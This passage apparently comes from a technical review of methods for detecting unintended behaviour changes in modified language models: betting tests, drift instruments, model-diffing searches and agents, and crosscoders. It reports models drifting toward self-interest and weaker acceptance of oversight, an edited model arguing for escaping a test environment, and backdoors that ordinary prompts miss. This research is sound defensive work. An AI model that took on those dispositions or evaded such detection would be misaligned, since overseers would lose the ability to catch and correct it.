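The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and rewriting questions, and tested each resulting model with a range of tolerances. The strictest was 0.0038, their estimate of the distance between the original Llama and the same model with different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7. The loosest was 0.076, the distance between the original and a version that someone had tuned to refuse less. With the strictest tolerance, the test detected all five fine-tunes in every run of up to 4,000 prompts.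 It detected a model less often as the tolerance approached that model's distance from the original, and rarely when the tolerance was above that distance.

One fine-tune set off three alarms in 24 runs at two of the tolerances that should have allowed it. If the true alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so this could be chance. Another possible explanation is that the estimated distance was too low.

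The most toxic model in this experiment had been fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than the model tuned to refuse less. Nobody trained it to be toxic, though the stereotype examples may have contributed.

### How the choice of tolerance decides the result

For translation, Richter and colleagues scored answers with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. They set the tolerance to the distance between Llama 3 8B's translations with a plain prompt and with a prompt that included examples. The examples raised the average score from 0.168 to 0.177, which gave a tolerance of about 0.0072. They then compared Llama, with the plain prompt, to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

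Aya is a separate model, so this result is weak evidence of how the test handles a small modification. Aya is also much better at translation than Llama. The test reacts to improvements as well as losses, so after an alarm someone still has to look at the answers to decide whether there is a regression.

With larger models, the same rule gave a tolerance about eight times as large. Examples in the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was 0.0604. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, 55% more than Llama with the plain prompt, but the test detected no change in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The tester had declared a change of about that size acceptable, so in a sense the test worked as intended, but I doubt many people who depend on translations would consider a 55% difference negligible.

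The tolerance's numerical value is also hard to interpret. When Richter and colleagues estimated the distance between Llama and two of its more heavily modified versions, the estimate kept rising as they trained the network on more data, up to the full dataset. A tester therefore has to estimate the tolerance with the same network and about as much data as the test itself will use.

Any two values of φ differ by less than 1, so a change that affects a share *p* of answers cannot produce a distance larger than *p*. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore allows any change, however severe, on about one prompt in 260, and a tolerance of 0.076 allows it on one in 13. A modified model that began threatening users in one answer out of 1,000 would stay within even the strict tolerance, and testing more prompts would not change that.

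Setting the tolerance to zero would help, but detection would be slow. No single prompt can double the gambler's wealth, so reaching 20 takes at least five threatening answers. Getting five takes about 5,000 prompts on average, in addition to those needed to train the network. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never reveal.

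### Behaviours that nobody chose to score

A toxicity score doesn't measure the quality of translation or medical advice. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off between narrow and broad measures. A narrow measure is sensitive to the change the tester expects but may miss others, while a broad measure covers more changes but is less sensitive to each.

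Their solution is to let the gambler change the measure during the test. In one version, a language model reads recent outputs and proposes concepts that may have become more or less common, and the next outputs determine whether the bet wins. On three real streams of text and images, including one from a tool that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same rate of false alarms.

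The monitor needs only a stored sample of the original model's data, so the original does not have to run alongside it. In the experiments, 30 examples were enough. This suits a tester who saved the original's answers before losing access to it. However, the guarantee is different. It sets a minimum for the average time until a false alarm, and it holds only approximately when the stored sample is small.

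### An instrument that measures the size of a drift

An alarm does not show how large the change is. Kaplan's instrument estimates the size of *disposition drift*, a change in stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests. It has 30 questions on self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or influence its task does not require), 30 on accepting human oversight, and 35 harmful requests. Another language model labels each reply as aligned or not, and the drift is the change in the share of aligned replies.

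Kaplan derives the instrument's thresholds from measured noise. In the null test, two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The smallest drift the instrument can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. A result becomes significant at the 5% level at 1.96 standard errors, and the additional 0.84 gives a real drift of this size an 80% chance of passing that threshold.

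For Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, this is about 3 points on self-interest. With reasoning off, or with Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 6.5 to 11 points, and for harmful requests it is 11 to 23. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, because labelling caused at most 16% of the noise and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest.

Kaplan ran the medical-advice experiment on both models. The table shows the drift in self-interest, in percentage points, for each share of harmful answers in the training data, compared with a fine-tune on correct answers only.

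| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The test detected the larger drifts, and lack of precision does not explain the drifts it missed when reasoning was on. For the 75% model with reasoning on, the data ruled out a drift of more than about 3 points. Reasoning capped at 256 tokens was enough to hide about four-fifths of this model's drift.

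Averaging over different behaviours can also hide a drift. In a preliminary run on seven dimensions of behaviour, fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18. Kaplan chose to focus on self-interest and oversight after seeing that run, but wrote new questions for the main experiments.

The choice of reference also matters, because comparing with a model fine-tuned on correct advice misses any damage that the correct advice itself caused. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points below the original's after fine-tuning on correct advice, and Qwen's fell 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan treats these results as exploratory. Someone who fine-tunes on harmless data needs to detect this kind of regression, so the original model is the better reference for them.

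### When the test finds nothing

If the gambler's wealth never reaches the threshold, the behaviour may be unchanged, the change may be within the tolerance, or the test may have needed more prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a betting test to catch providers that secretly send 30% of requests to a substitute model. The test took about 28 queries on average to detect a model of a different size from the same family, and about 68 to detect a different model. When the only change was a small difference in temperature, the test raised an alarm in fewer than 1% of runs of up to 200 queries. The paper rightly treats a run without an alarm as indeterminate.

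Better prompts might settle some of these cases, but Richter and colleagues left the choice of prompts to future work. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) addresses that choice for a similar audit, selecting each prompt based on which bets have succeeded so far.

When a test finds no significant drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift the data could still allow. With reasoning off and a harmful share of 25%, the measured drift of −4.7 points was not significant, but the data were compatible with a drift of up to about 9 points. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference for a negligible drift, but did not set that figure before taking the measurements.

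A betting test can also provide positive evidence that little has changed if the tester reverses the hypothesis and bets against the assumption that the model has become worse by more than the tolerance. This is easier for a single average, such as accuracy, than for Richter and colleagues' distance, which would require showing that no network can find a large gap.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tests whether an update has reduced a model's accuracy on tasks with definite answers. When the old and new models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so if they disagree on fewer than 1% of requests, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than 1 percentage point. This check does not require knowing the correct answers. In the experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any human labels. For the rest, people label only a sample of the disagreements. The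 guarantees do not extend to open-ended text that a judge has to assess.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a test with three possible verdicts: accuracy improved, worsened, or stayed within the tolerance. The third requires two successful bets, one against a rise of at least the tolerance and one against a fall of at least that size. Each bet must reach 2/α, or 40 for a 5% error rate, because two of the test's four null hypotheses can be true at once. A language model predicts the result for every prompt, and people label selected prompts until the evidence supports one of the verdicts.

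Being able to stop the test at any time only slightly increases the number of samples needed for such a certificate. With the method in *Where Did the Update Go?*, an update with no changes outside the declared range passes at a 2% tolerance after 172 samples. A test with a fixed sample size would need 149 samples without a failure to support the same claim.

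## An automated search for side effects of distillation, editing and unlearning

Richter and colleagues' test requires a score for one behaviour, so someone must first suspect that this behaviour has changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that doesn't require a prior suspicion. One language model reads answers from the original and modified models and describes how they differ. Another then tests whether that description helps to tell the two models apart on new answers. The search needs only answers from both models, not training data, weights or activations.

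### From a prompt bank to a tested statement

The search begins by sorting a prompt bank into groups with similar meanings. Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and puts prompts with similar numbers together. Pope and colleagues used three public sets:

- Persona, from Anthropic, has 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits and opinions, such as agreeableness or an interest in science. The prompt asks the model whether it would say the statement. The set was already sorted, so each trait served as a group.
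- BOLD, from Amazon, has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish, which the researchers sorted into 50 groups.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, which they sorted into 15 groups.

Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The researchers set aside part of each group for testing. From the rest, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads 20 answers by each model and describes in at most 100 words how the two sets differ, focusing on content more than style. Comparing answers on one subject at a time makes it easier to distinguish differences between the models from differences between the prompts.

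A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the judge. It receives the description of the original model and one of the set-aside prompts with an answer, but isn't told which model wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description. After 80 to 400 ratings, half for each model, the researchers calculate the AUC, which here is the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the modified one. They also calculate a p-value with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than the other.

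If the description doesn't help, the AUC should be close to 0.5, with a standard error of about 1/√(3*N*) for *N* ratings. That is 0.053 for 120 ratings and 0.029 for 400.

### Correcting for many tests

Testing 135 descriptions of two identical models at the usual 5% threshold would produce about seven false findings. Dividing the threshold by 135 would prevent nearly all of these but also discard many real differences. Pope and colleagues instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the findings that pass the test, to 5%.

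They use a rule that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The tester sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with a limit of 0.05 × *i*/*M*. The last p-value that is within its limit passes, along with all the smaller ones. With five tests, the result might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | passes |
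| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | passes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | passes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | fails |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | fails |

Without a correction, four of the five would pass. With a threshold of 0.05 divided by five, only one would.

The limit loosens as more findings pass, which makes sense because a few false findings do less harm in a long list of real ones. If 40 descriptions pass, about two may be false, and the tester cannot know which. If the two models are identical, every finding is false, so the rule should report a finding in no more than 5% of searches.

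### A check with planted personas

Pope and colleagues first checked whether the search could find differences they had planted. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer like a person with a particular trait, such as an interest in music, a desire for power or a belief in Hinduism. They tested 36 such personas and ran the search four times for each.

The prompts came from the 36 matching Persona categories, but only the 35 unrelated categories counted, so the search had to detect a Hindu persona from answers about other subjects. In one case, the prompt was a statement that same-sex attraction is natural. The ordinary model cited current science and said it was an AI. The other model cited the Vedas and dharma, and GPT-5 described it as answering from a Hindu point of view.

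Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each validated description matched the planted persona, and at least one did in every run. On average, 65% of the unrelated categories revealed the persona, ranging from 88% for the persona that wished to influence the world to 10% for the one that opposed LGBTQ rights. Pope and colleagues think Gemini was reluctant to play the latter.

Requiring one match among 35 categories makes the test easy to pass, since a lenient judge could find one by mistake. Two of the researchers labelled 60 of the descriptions and agreed with the judge on 77% and 83% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other (77%). With that much disagreement, the 10% for the anti-LGBTQ persona, or three to four categories per run, could be partly error, so the 65% average is better evidence that the search works.

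A planted persona also changes a model much more than most modifications do. The descriptions in this experiment had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the real modifications below. The check therefore shows little about how many subtle changes the search would miss.

### Results for three real modifications

The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets.

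| Modification | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 | Ratings per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) | 120 |
| Ten factual edits | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) | 200 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) | 400 |

The number of ratings differs between methods, so the counts of findings are not directly comparable. Unlearning had the most sensitive test and still produced the fewest findings, so it is more likely that its side effects were smaller. The edits had more ratings than distillation on BOLD, which may partly explain why they produced more findings.

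In the distillation case, DeepSeek trained Llama 3.1 8B on a large collection of reasoning written by its R1 model. The modified model stayed on the question, described itself as an AI without goals of its own, and rejected harmful ideas. The original digressed into stories, invented human biographies for itself, and sometimes endorsed deception. Most of these changes are improvements, so not all of the 108 findings are regressions.

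Pope and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training on human feedback carried over to the smaller model along with the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the original model had apparently never been trained as an assistant, in which case almost any training on a chatbot's answers would have had a similar effect. The modified model also occasionally used the Chinese Communist Party's framing of a subject, in six of the persona groups in one run. Someone who wanted only better reasoning from R1 might not have thought to test for this less welcome change.

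### Ten edited facts and a drift towards Albania

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a model's weights without retraining the whole model. Pope and colleagues used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that ROME treats part of one layer as a memory that links subjects to facts, and installs a new link by making a small change to that part's weights.

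*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the usual tests of an edit. The model should give the new answer to the original question (reliability) and to paraphrases of it (generalisation), while its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same (locality). Many studies do not check whether the model can also reason from the new fact (portability).

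One of the ten edits to Llama 3 8B made the model answer that Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. On average, the edits raised accuracy from 0.36 to 0.98, both on the exact questions and on paraphrases. Locality averaged only 0.80, where 1 would mean no change, so the ordinary tests already showed some sign of side effects.

The search found that, given the start of a sentence about an entertainer, the original model usually described the person's career, while the edited model often described the person as an exile, a political prisoner or the winner of a human rights award, with connections to Albania or the Soviet Union. The edited model also tended to turn ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales. In one run, GPT-5's summary of the findings linked the shift towards political content to 15 BOLD groups and 11 TruthfulQA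 groups, but only 4 persona groups.

The usual way to score the Persona statements missed all of this. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer, and these moved by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. It ignores the rest of the answer, where a model can start writing about Belarus even if it agrees with the statement as often as before.

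The edits could plausibly have caused the drift, since two of the new answers were Tirana and Tajikistan, and another edit concerned the Kh-58, a Soviet missile. But none of the edits mentioned Belarus, which also appeared in the drift. The researchers could have tested this explanation by making ten edits about unrelated places and checking whether the drift changed, but the study has no such control.

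The edited model also seemed more likely to justify deception and seek influence, but the evidence for this is weaker. For example, one description was that the edited model more often argued for escaping a restricted test environment. This description had an AUC of 0.584 in its own group but 0.492 in the others, which is no better than guessing.

The count of 41 findings on the persona prompts is uncertain. Its standard deviation across the three runs was 12, and in a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, only 9 to 19 descriptions passed, depending on how many answers GPT-5 had read.

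Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why a small edit can have wide effects. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. To measure the effect of an edit in direction *k*, they calculate

*R*ₖ = |*c*ₖ| / *s*ₖ,

where *c*ₖ is the shift that the edit causes and *s*ₖ is the typical size of the activations in that direction before the edit. A shift of 0.1 is negligible if the typical size is 10, but if it is 0.01, the shift is ten times larger than the normal signal. In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they measured, the strongest direction was millions of times stronger than the weakest. They don't assume that the weak directions carry any meaning, so the theory can help to explain why an edit disturbs a model but not why the model writes about Albania.

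Further edits add to the damage. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models edited with the original version of ROME broke down within 100 successive edits. Models edited with a corrected version survived 5,000, although their performance on other tasks still declined slowly. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that ROME edits increasingly damaged a small Llama model's general knowledge, in medicine and other subjects. Ren and colleagues found that leaving the weights alone and storing the new facts as text for the model to look up outperformed every weight-editing method they tried.

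### An unlearning result that depends on the prompts

The third modified model was a version of Llama 2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. Across the three runs, the search found no differences on the persona prompts and only two on TruthfulQA. A tester who used only these prompts could have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

On BOLD, however, an average of 10 of the 50 descriptions passed. When finishing a sentence about an actor or a church, the modified model more often left a blank, listed options without choosing one, or gave a vague or wrong answer. The effect was mild, with a highest AUC of 0.644. A plausible reason for the contrast is that finishing a sentence about a named person requires much more factual knowledge than giving an opinion about a persona statement. Making the model forget one set of names may have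 weakened its knowledge of others.

None of the findings on BOLD mentioned Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues see this as a strength, because the search found side effects without prompts about the unlearned topic. But it also means the search missed the intended change, presumably the largest one.

A null result also depends on the judge. Across all three prompt banks, ten descriptions of the unlearned model passed with Qwen as the judge, two with GPT-5 nano and only one with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen's result still counts as evidence, because a judge cannot reliably tell the models apart on unseen answers unless they differ. A judge that fails to tell them apart may just be poor at the task, so its failure doesn't show that the models are alike.

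### Where to get the prompts

Public prompt sets such as these are free, let other people repeat a test, and cover subjects that a tester might not think of. However, some of their prompts, such as Wikipedia sentences to complete, are unlike most requests that customers send to a support assistant.

Logs of real requests are closer to actual use. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. On these prompts, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7% in the stable version. The study also found that for *model diffing*, which means comparing two models to find what changed between them, a search by a language model did about as well as one based on a network's internal features.

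Logs are less useful for rare behaviours. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The search detected its harmful advice, but the difference appeared on only 17 of 500 test prompts (3.4%). A tester with 50 prompts would expect to see it about twice.

The search of chat logs missed the change in a third model, a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. This assumption shows in the model's answer to "What should I wear to a wedding?", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal it. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference. The researchers then selected 513 more promising prompts from a sample of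 nearly 20,000 and still found no difference.

A language model can write prompts to test for a suspected regression, but someone has to suspect it first. A vague request may produce prompts that are too uniform. For Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for 50 short and varied prompts covering the full range of what users ask. All 50 were in English and under 30 words, and none contained a spelling mistake. They would be unlikely to reveal a regression that affects long documents, Korean or text with typos.

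Prompts on contentious subjects may be especially good at revealing differences. In the check with planted personas, prompts about wanting a large following revealed 95% of the other personas and prompts about life having no meaning revealed 94%, but prompts about deferring to experts revealed 42%. These were personas that one model was told to adopt, so the result may not hold for fine-tunes.

The hospital in the earlier example would most naturally start with its past requests, because worse answers to those would affect its own staff and patients. It could then add public prompts on other subjects, and prompts written to test whatever its fine-tuning data might have disturbed. The unlearning result suggests reporting results for each set separately, since an average over all 200 groups would have made the damage on BOLD look much smaller.

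### What a validated description means

A description passes if it helps the judge tell the models apart, so it can pass without being true in every detail. Suppose GPT-5 writes that the modified model gives shorter answers and makes more medical mistakes. If the answers are shorter, the judge may tell the models apart by length alone, and the description would then pass even if the claim about mistakes is wrong.

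The actual descriptions often combine many claims, because each additional clue can help the judge. When Pope and colleagues shortened some of them by hand, the AUC usually fell. For one about narcissism in the distillation case, it fell from 0.900 to 0.746, so the details they cut had evidently helped the judge. GPT-5's summaries of recurring themes are easier to read than the individual descriptions, but the researchers did not test the themes.

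A tester who wants to rely on one claim should therefore test it separately. For the drift towards Albania, they could count how often each model mentions Albania in a new set of answers. The count would also show how common the problem is, which an AUC does not.

Pope and colleagues paid about $0.09 to have language models write and test each description, or roughly $18 for all 200 descriptions in one run on one modification. These figures exclude the computing cost of generating the answers, which numbered 16,000 to 82,000 for each combination of modification and prompt bank.

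### Agents that choose their own questions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a model-diffing agent, a language model that sends prompts to two others and uses their responses to choose the next prompts. It can follow up on signs of a difference between the two models, which a search over a fixed prompt bank cannot do. The crawl for refused topics in R1 1776 also generated its own prompts, but it searched only for refusals.

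Each run begins with one of the 50 prompts that Gemini wrote. The agent then has ten turns, in which it can request up to five answers to a prompt from each model. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical, try to disprove any pattern it notices, and report no difference if the pattern fails on new prompts.

The team used the agent to compare three pairs of Gemini models, with 50 runs and nearly 50 findings for each pair. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the sex and the name. This looks like a real regression that a standard benchmark would be unlikely to catch. The agent also found improvements. For example, Gemini 3 Flash wrote exactly the requested number of words, which Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do.

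When both models were the same, the agent produced few false reports. The team expects even fewer if a separate agent checks each finding. That seems likely, because the same agent currently chooses the prompts, notices a pattern and decides whether it is real, with no formal correction for the number of patterns it considered. Suppose that half of all answers from both models contain a joke. The chance that five answers from one model all contain a joke and five from the other contain none, or the reverse, is about 0.2%. But across 100 independent features that are equally common, the chance of at least one such split is 18%. Testing on new prompts should eliminate most of these coincidences if the agent does it properly.

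The team also planted changes that applied only under certain conditions. In one test, a model replied in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words. The agent reported that it did so for prompts under about 175 characters, which the team accepted as correct. The agent was generally better at identifying what had changed than at identifying when the change applied. The hardest condition to come across was probably a spelling mistake in the prompt, since none of the starting prompts contained one. In one run with that condition, the agent missed a switch to British English and instead reported a difference in whether the models called themselves Gemini.

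When the change was subtle, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four, an agent that could compare the modified model with the original almost always did better than one that saw only the modified model. In one example, the agent with both models reported the change in indentation. The agent with only the modified model reported that the model named all dogs and cats Barnaby, which the original may also have done.

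The agent also failed to find the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman. It found that the modified model gave shorter answers with less formatting, left out its working on puzzles, and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. Google DeepMind argues that the agent failed because of the test model, which had changed in many ways besides the intended one. A reader who commented on the post attributes the short answers to the training examples, which were written in a style unlike a chatbot's. Somebody checking a fine-tune before release would find it useful to know about these side effects, but the released model would still assume that its users were women.

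The more obvious changes may have hidden it, because the agent ends a run once it has validated one difference, and separate runs can find the same one. Pope and colleagues' search partly avoids this by telling GPT-5 which themes it has already covered. In the distillation case, this instruction made the descriptions slightly more varied, but slightly fewer passed (117 of 135, compared with 124 without it).

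## Predicting side effects from a model's internal activity

A fine-tune can change a model in ways that its answers to ordinary prompts don't reveal, as with the Gemma model that assumed its users were women. Comparing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's might expose such changes. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes MNEME, a method that runs both models on general text, finds which internal features became stronger or weaker, and uses those features to predict what the modification damaged. The text comes from The Pile, a large public collection of varied writing, or from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million chatbot conversations. MNEME requires the weights of both models, but no fine-tuning data.

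### Splitting activations into features

A model's activations at each layer form a list of numbers (2,304 in Gemma 2 2B). Most of these numbers respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret individually. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across the whole list that each match one concept. A model can represent many more features than the list has numbers if only a few are active at once.

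A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns these features from examples. Its encoder reads an activation *x* and gives each feature *i* a strength *f*ᵢ, which is zero for most features. Its decoder stores a vector *d*ᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the activation by adding up the vectors in proportion to their strengths, which gives an approximation *x̂*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖.

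The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. The penalty forces the network to rebuild each activation from a few features, which tends to make those features easier to interpret.

### One dictionary for two models

Two autoencoders trained separately on two models would learn two dictionaries of features, and someone would then have to match them. A *crosscoder*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models. Both read the same text, and the encoder gives each feature a single strength, but each model has its own decoder. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the objective as

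Σₘ ‖*x*ᵐ − *x̂*ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ Σₘ ‖*d*ᵢᵐ‖,

where *m* stands for the original or the modified model.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the modified model's activations, a long vector in the original's decoder would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. The lengths of the two vectors therefore indicate which model uses the feature. A common measure is

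*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ^mod‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ^orig‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ^mod‖).

Lengths of 0.8 in both models give 0.5, which marks a shared feature. Lengths of 0.02 in the original and 0.98 in the modified model give 0.98, which suggests that the modification added the feature. A value near 0 suggests that the modification removed the feature, which is the most important case when looking for regressions.

MNEME's crosscoder replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the 100*n* strongest feature activations in a batch of *n* inputs and sets the rest to zero. Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, using activations from layer 14 and a dictionary of roughly 100,000 or more features.

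### From a changed feature to a prediction

In the unlearning experiments, the researchers used decoder lengths to identify which features had changed. For fine-tuned models, they used *latent scaling*, which removes one feature from the rebuilt activations and calculates, for each model, what multiple of the feature's vector best makes up the difference from the actual activations. A larger multiple in the fine-tuned model than in the original means that fine-tuning amplified the feature, and a smaller one means that it weakened the feature.

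Llama 3.1 70B then read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and wrote a short description of the feature. For example, one feature responded to terms about the properties and reactions of molecules. A language model reduced each description to a label of one or two words, in this case "chemistry". If unlearning has changed the chemistry features, MNEME predicts that the model will do worse on chemistry questions.

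### Predictions on five models

Kassem and colleagues made three models forget hazardous biology from WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. They then ran the models on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, to find which subjects the models now did worse on. They matched each of MNEME's labels to the nearest MMLU subject only after MNEME had produced them. Their score, which they call accuracy, is the share of the weakened subjects that MNEME had named.

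The researchers next studied emergent misalignment in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fine-tuned on insecure code. They scored lost knowledge in the same way on MMLU-Pro. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which feature descriptions matched known examples of misaligned behaviour, and measured how many of the matching features fine-tuning had amplified. For example, a feature description about the word "bomb" matched a prompt about wishing to make one.

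For the third scenario, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless Alpaca data and another on ten examples that train absolute obedience but contain nothing explicitly toxic. They scored both models on harmful features.

| Modification and model | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Zephyr 7B | 88% or 98% | 41% | 47% |
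| Unlearning, Llama 3 8B | 92% | 45% | 47% |
| Insecure code, Qwen, lost subjects | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Insecure code, Qwen, harmful features | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Obedience examples, Llama 2 7B | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Alpaca, Llama 2 7B | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

GPT-4o guessed from the subject of the modification alone, without access to the models. The paper also compares MNEME with an "oracle" that is given the correct answers and so always scores 100%. "Near-oracle" performance therefore means a score close to 100%.

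Some of the paper's figures conflict. Zephyr's score is 88% in the chart and 98% in the text. The introduction gives 50% for emergent misalignment and 85% for benign fine-tuning, both lower than the detailed results. For lost subjects in Qwen, the paper reports 92.2% accuracy and 63.0% recall, even though its definition of accuracy is the same as recall. If the recall figure is right, MNEME missed more than a third of those subjects.

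The scoring is a bigger problem, because it does not penalise false alarms. A method that named every MMLU subject would score 100%. Random guessing scored about 47% because it named about half of them, so MNEME's 92% is impressive only if it named far fewer than 92% of the subjects. With around 100,000 features to label, it could easily have named most of them. The MMLU-Pro results include precision, the share of predictions that were correct, but random guessing has a precision of 100% there, so every subject it could pick must have counted as damaged. The random guessing scores on the two Llama 2 models imply the same.

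Some of the damage was obvious, such as Llama 3 8B's fall from 74.6% to 25.7% in professional medicine, which is about what guessing would score on four-option questions. But Zephyr's tenth-largest drop, in jurisprudence, was from 79 to 76 correct answers out of 108, which could easily be luck. Zephyr also lost 21 points in computer security. Some of that loss may have been intended, because WMDP covers cybersecurity as well as biology, but it would be a surprising side effect of forgetting biology alone.

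On Alpaca, GPT-4o's guess was slightly better than MNEME's prediction. Kassem and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o inferred that ordinary fine-tuning can erase safety behaviour. Its training data may also have included this finding, since Qi and colleagues had reported it for the same model and dataset in 2023. The obedience examples are a better test, because GPT-4o's guess was poor there. In all the tests of harmful features, though, the researchers had a list of harmful prompts and answers to match against the descriptions, which a tester who doesn't suspect anything would not have.

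In an earlier version of the abstract, Kassem and colleagues reported that retraining on text that strongly activated the changed features partly reversed the damage. That result would make the method more useful, but the published abstract omits it.

### Features that only look new

A crosscoder can mark a feature as belonging to only one model when both have it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace this error to the penalty in the original objective and identify two ways it happens.

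In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak contribution. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the modified model's activations and 0.04 to the original's, and the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.1. For an isolated feature, the crosscoder minimises its objective by keeping the true contribution minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. It therefore keeps 0.95 in the modified model and zero in the original, so the concept wrongly looks new.

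In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with strength 1 and vectors of length 1 in both decoders adds a penalty of 2λ. Two separate features, one for each model, add λ each, so the total is the same and the objective does not favour the shared version.

Minder and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no chat training, with the chat version. The original type of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but latent scaling showed that most were also present in the base model. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided this error because it doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, and because splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited places for active features. Most of the features it marked as unique passed the latent scaling check. One responded when a user stated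 something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas.

They also tested whether these features affected the model's answers. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the output and the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most one-sided decoder vectors and divided them in half. The more one-sided half reduced the divergence near the start of an answer by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original type of crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the more important features.

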